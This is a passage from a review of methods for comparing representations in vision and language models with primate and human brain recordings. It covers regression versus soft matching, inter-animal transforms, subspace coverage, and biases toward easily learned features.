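To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of a 300-million-parameter model on ten million images each. One was trained on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, which suggests that some of what networks share with the visual brain doesn't depend on seeing everyday objects. The copy trained on photographs matched best in every region studied, even V1. But the people in the scanner had viewed everyday photographs, so the other two copies had to process a kind of image they weren't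 trained on. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest showing people other kinds of image as well.

### Active and passive viewing

An animal's current task also affects the match. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, recorded from the IT cortex of two macaques while the monkeys either just looked at 1,320 images or had to tell apart the objects in those same images. The 38 models they tested predicted the neurons better during passive viewing, by a modest margin that was consistent across models. The researchers had expected models optimised for object recognition to predict the neurons better during the task.

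Doing the task reduced the predictions most for responses at 170–200 milliseconds, and less for those at 70–100 milliseconds. Late responses include signals that return from later stages of processing, which most vision models lack. Responses might also be noisier during the task, but noise alone wouldn't explain why they predicted behavioural accuracy on the images better than the passive responses did. (This is a conference abstract, and one of its claims is doubtful. It reports that reverse prediction, from neurons to model units, was also significantly better during passive viewing, but gives a p-value of 0.577.)

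Passive recordings are therefore a reasonable starting point for identifying features. They capture much of the early response, the part that current models predict best. But a unit that matches a neuron while the monkey is only looking may match it less well when the monkey has to use what it sees.

### What a match means when the tasks differ

A match between systems with different tasks is harder to explain away. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) report in *High-level visual representations in the human brain* that high-level visual areas in people resemble language models. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues found in *Monkey See, Model Knew* that language models also predict visual responses in macaques. The influence of language on the visual system could explain the result in people but not the one in macaques, which have no language. A better explanation for the macaque result is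 that text and vision both reflect which things resemble each other or occur together in the world.

To see how the tasks affect the strength of the evidence, suppose a researcher finds a candidate feature, which may be real or an artefact, in one network and looks for it in another. The probabilities in the first two rows of the table are invented.

| | Same task | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|
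| Chance of a match if the feature is real | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of a match if it is an artefact | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that it is real after a match, from 50% | 89% | 94% |
| Chance that it is real after no match, from 50% | 18% | 42% |

Systems with different tasks share fewer artefacts, so a match between them is stronger evidence that a feature is real. But the second system may have no use for a real feature. A network that estimates distances, for example, could ignore dog breeds. A failed match is therefore weak evidence against the feature when the tasks differ. The advantage of different tasks shrinks if both networks learned from the same images.

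### Fits that are too flexible or too strict

The choice of mapping involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether raw pixels match a neuron that responds to dogs. A good image classifier can detect a dog in a photograph from its pixels. If the mapping were as complicated as that classifier, the pixels would match the neuron very well, although no pixel represents dogs. Testing on new photographs wouldn't expose the problem, because the mapping would work on those too.

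Linear regression rules out this extreme case but is still flexible enough to hide differences. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that training improved the match between networks and human IT cortex by 57%, and that fitting the networks' features to the brain data improved it by a further 124%. After training and fitting, every architecture matched IT cortex about equally well.

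*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tested whether flexible fitting can identify the model that produced a set of behavioural responses. The researchers generated artificial responses from each candidate model in turn, fitted all the candidates to those responses, and checked whether the model that generated them fit best. Even with millions of simulated trials, the correct model did so less than 80% of the time. The researchers traced the errors mainly to the linear transformation used in the fit, which changed the models' geometry.

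A mapping can also be too strict. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* notes that estimates of the number of neurons in the neocortex differ by up to a factor of two between people. One-to-one pairing would therefore leave some neurons unpaired, and two healthy people's brains would count as partly mismatched.

### The strictest mapping that still aligns animals

The same paper proposes using the differences between animals to choose the mapping. Its *inter-animal transform class* is the smallest set of functions that maps responses in a brain area from one animal to another as accurately as possible. If two mouse brains match only after a linear transformation, a model of the mouse brain should be allowed a linear transformation too, but nothing more flexible.

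Nobody can search every possible set of functions, so the researchers compared familiar ones, such as soft matching and regression. For each, they measured how well one subject's responses predicted another's in the same area, then whether the mapping could still tell different areas apart. They combined the two in a *silhouette score*,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same area in different subjects, and b is the average dissimilarity between responses from different areas. Suppose a strict mapping gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.8. It finds little in common even within an area, and its score is 0.25. A very flexible one might give a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, for a score of 0.5. One in between, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, would score 0.67.

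The researchers first tried this on copies of an AlexNet trained from different random starts, where they could record every unit. Linear regression predicted one copy's intermediate layers only moderately well from another's. The cause was the nonlinear function applied to each unit, here log(1 + eˣ). The copies were close to linearly related before this function, less so after it, and more so again at the next layer.

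For example, suppose a unit receives inputs of −2, 0 and 2 on three images, and its counterpart in the other copy receives 2, 0 and −2. After the function, the first unit outputs 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13, and the second outputs the same numbers in reverse order. A straight line fits the inputs exactly but explains only 78% of the variance in the outputs. The *zippering transform* solves this by undoing the function, fitting a linear map and applying the function again. It predicted the other copy nearly as well as a seven-layer network did, and it was better at telling layers apart. Soft matching was worse than regression at both.

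In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate zippering transform also predicted the responses of other mice best, and soft matching predicted them worst. In fMRI recordings from people, however, ordinary regression did best, perhaps because voxels are too coarse to show the effect of the nonlinear function.

Soft matching has a disadvantage in the mouse data because the researchers recorded only a sample of each animal's neurons. A neuron's true counterpart in another mouse was probably not recorded, and regression can approximate it from several neurons that were. But soft matching also did worst in the simulated networks, where no units were missing, so sampling can't fully explain its poor performance.

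The proposal also requires mapping in both directions, as one would between two animals. Khosla and Williams had earlier used soft matching to find differences between vision models that regression missed. The new analysis found even larger differences with regression when it also predicted the models from the brain, so a stricter mapping isn't the only way to expose a model's extra features.

However, the method selects a mapping by how well it recognises brain areas, which is a different goal from identifying features, and regression still can't identify the axes. The researchers expect the true class of mappings to preserve the axes that animals share, which would place it between soft matching and unrestricted linear maps, but nobody has estimated it yet.

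### Equal scores can hide different dimensions

Models can now predict one person's brain activity as well as another person's brain can, at least with regression. Höfling and colleagues found that the best models matched or exceeded this level in almost every visual area they tested. Models have an advantage in this comparison because their activity, unlike another person's recordings, contains no measurement noise.

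They therefore also required a model layer that matches V1 to have a profile of scores across all the areas similar to V1's own. V1 in one person resembles V1 in another, but it also resembles V2 to some degree and a face area to a lesser degree. These profiles were very stable from person to person, yet even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Models with nearly the same score for an area could have very different profiles.

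Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, look inside a single area. A prediction score is an average, so two sources can earn the same score by predicting different parts of the brain's response. The method has three steps:

1. Split the repeated recordings of one person into two halves and predict each half from the other, many times. The response patterns that these predictions consistently recover become the reference directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each with a weight for how consistently it was recovered.
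2. Predict the same person's responses from a model or another person's brain. The predicted responses span a subspace, with perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of Q.
3. Calculate how much of each reference direction lies in that subspace, which is ‖Qᵀuⱼ‖². The result is 1 if the direction lies entirely inside and 0 if it is perpendicular.

The researchers applied this to early and intermediate visual areas in eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs. Predictions from other people's brains covered 96% of the first reference direction and a weighted average of 87% of the first ten.

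They then compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same architecture. In 29 cases the two had almost the same prediction accuracy (their correlations differed by at most 0.01). In 23 of these, their coverage differed by more than it did for 90% of the pairs of human brains with similarly close accuracy. The trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of the 23, a difference that a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed.

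A fit that uses more dimensions will tend to cover more of the reference, whatever those dimensions represent. But the advantage of training remained when Nakamura and colleagues fixed the number of dimensions at two or three. They also warn that coverage doesn't measure how accurately a source predicts each direction. They don't interpret the directions individually, because these can rotate among nearly equivalent solutions. The method can therefore show that a model is missing part of what brains share, but not which feature is missing.

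The ordinary and adversarially robust ResNet-50s are another example. They predicted IT responses about equally well, but *Parametric control along encoding axes IT* (Prince, 2025) reports that images designed with the robust one controlled the neurons better in two monkeys.

### Features that a comparison overlooks

Even a network's most important features can be hard to match if they account for little of its activity. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) that show this with known features. A small network with 32 binary inputs learned an easy task, reporting the value of a single input, and a hard one, reporting whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

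The network learned both tasks perfectly, and its output depended on both features in the same way. Yet in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Even the units that encoded the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one, so comparing single units would also mostly match them by the easy feature.

Suppose regression is used to predict this layer from a second network that has both features. If the rest of the variance is unpredictable, the regression explains about 55% of the total. If the second network lacks the hard feature, it still explains 50%. RSA showed a similar bias. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task, and very different from one trained only on the hard task.

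The order of learning causes part of the gap. Networks usually learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variance. Training a network on the hard task first narrowed the gap. Features that were common in the training data also tended to take up more of the variance.

Networks can compute a complex feature, such as XOR, in several ways. One network might subtract a unit for "A and B" from a unit for "A or B", while another might add units for "only A" and "only B".

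| A | B | "A or B", "A and B" | "Only A", "only B" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks always give the correct answer, but the first network represents the second and third rows identically, and the second network represents the first and last rows identically. So no function, however flexible, can convert either representation fully into the other. The RSA score, the correlation between the two networks' distances, is −0.79. A researcher could easily conclude that the two networks have nothing in common.

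This is also a problem for methods that use agreement between brains as the standard. If two people compute a complex feature in incompatible ways, neither brain will fully predict the other's version. This lowers the ceiling, so a model can reach it without having the feature at all. Lampinen and colleagues point to language comprehension, where the dimensions that people share account for less than half of the explainable variance within each person. Nakamura and colleagues avoid part of this problem by taking their reference from repeated recordings of the same person, but they still judge models against what other people's brains recover.

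Giving every dimension equal weight wouldn't solve the problem, because many low-variance dimensions are only noise. Ablation helps confirm that a network uses a known feature, but researchers usually choose what to ablate with the same methods that are biased towards strong features. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from behaviour instead. If a network can do something that none of its matched features explains, at least one important feature is missing from the list.

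### The six groups of experiments compared

The table summarises the main comparisons in each of the six groups of experiments. The last column covers only tests that changed the network itself.

| Experiments | What was matched | Inputs | Tasks | Mapping | Baseline or ceiling | Test of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single units in separate networks | Units, one at a time | Same images or text | Usually the same | Pairing by correlation | Random mixtures of units; rotated axes | Ablation of universal units as a group |
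| Sparse features in language models | Autoencoder latents | Same text | Predicting text | Pairing by direction or activity; shared dictionaries | Second autoencoder on the same network | Ablation, distorted by one dominant direction |
| 162 vision models | 50 dimensions per model | 22,248 photographs of objects | Naming objects, matching captions, learning without labels | One-to-one pairing of dimensions | Shuffled images; repeated factorization | None |
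| Language models and human brains | Layers or latents with voxels | Same text, read or heard | Predicting text; reading or listening | Linear regression, often with few weights | Surprisal; random sets of latents | Grammar tests on an altered BERT, with mixed results |
| Vision models and visual cortex | Units or channels with neurons or voxels | Same photographs | Mostly recognising objects; viewing or telling objects apart | Best single unit; regression in one or both directions | Another monkey's or person's brain | None |
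| Attention heads and EEG | Heads with a table of EEG distances | Same patterns, as words or icons | Completing the pattern | RSA for each head | Removal of random heads | Ablation in 17 models |
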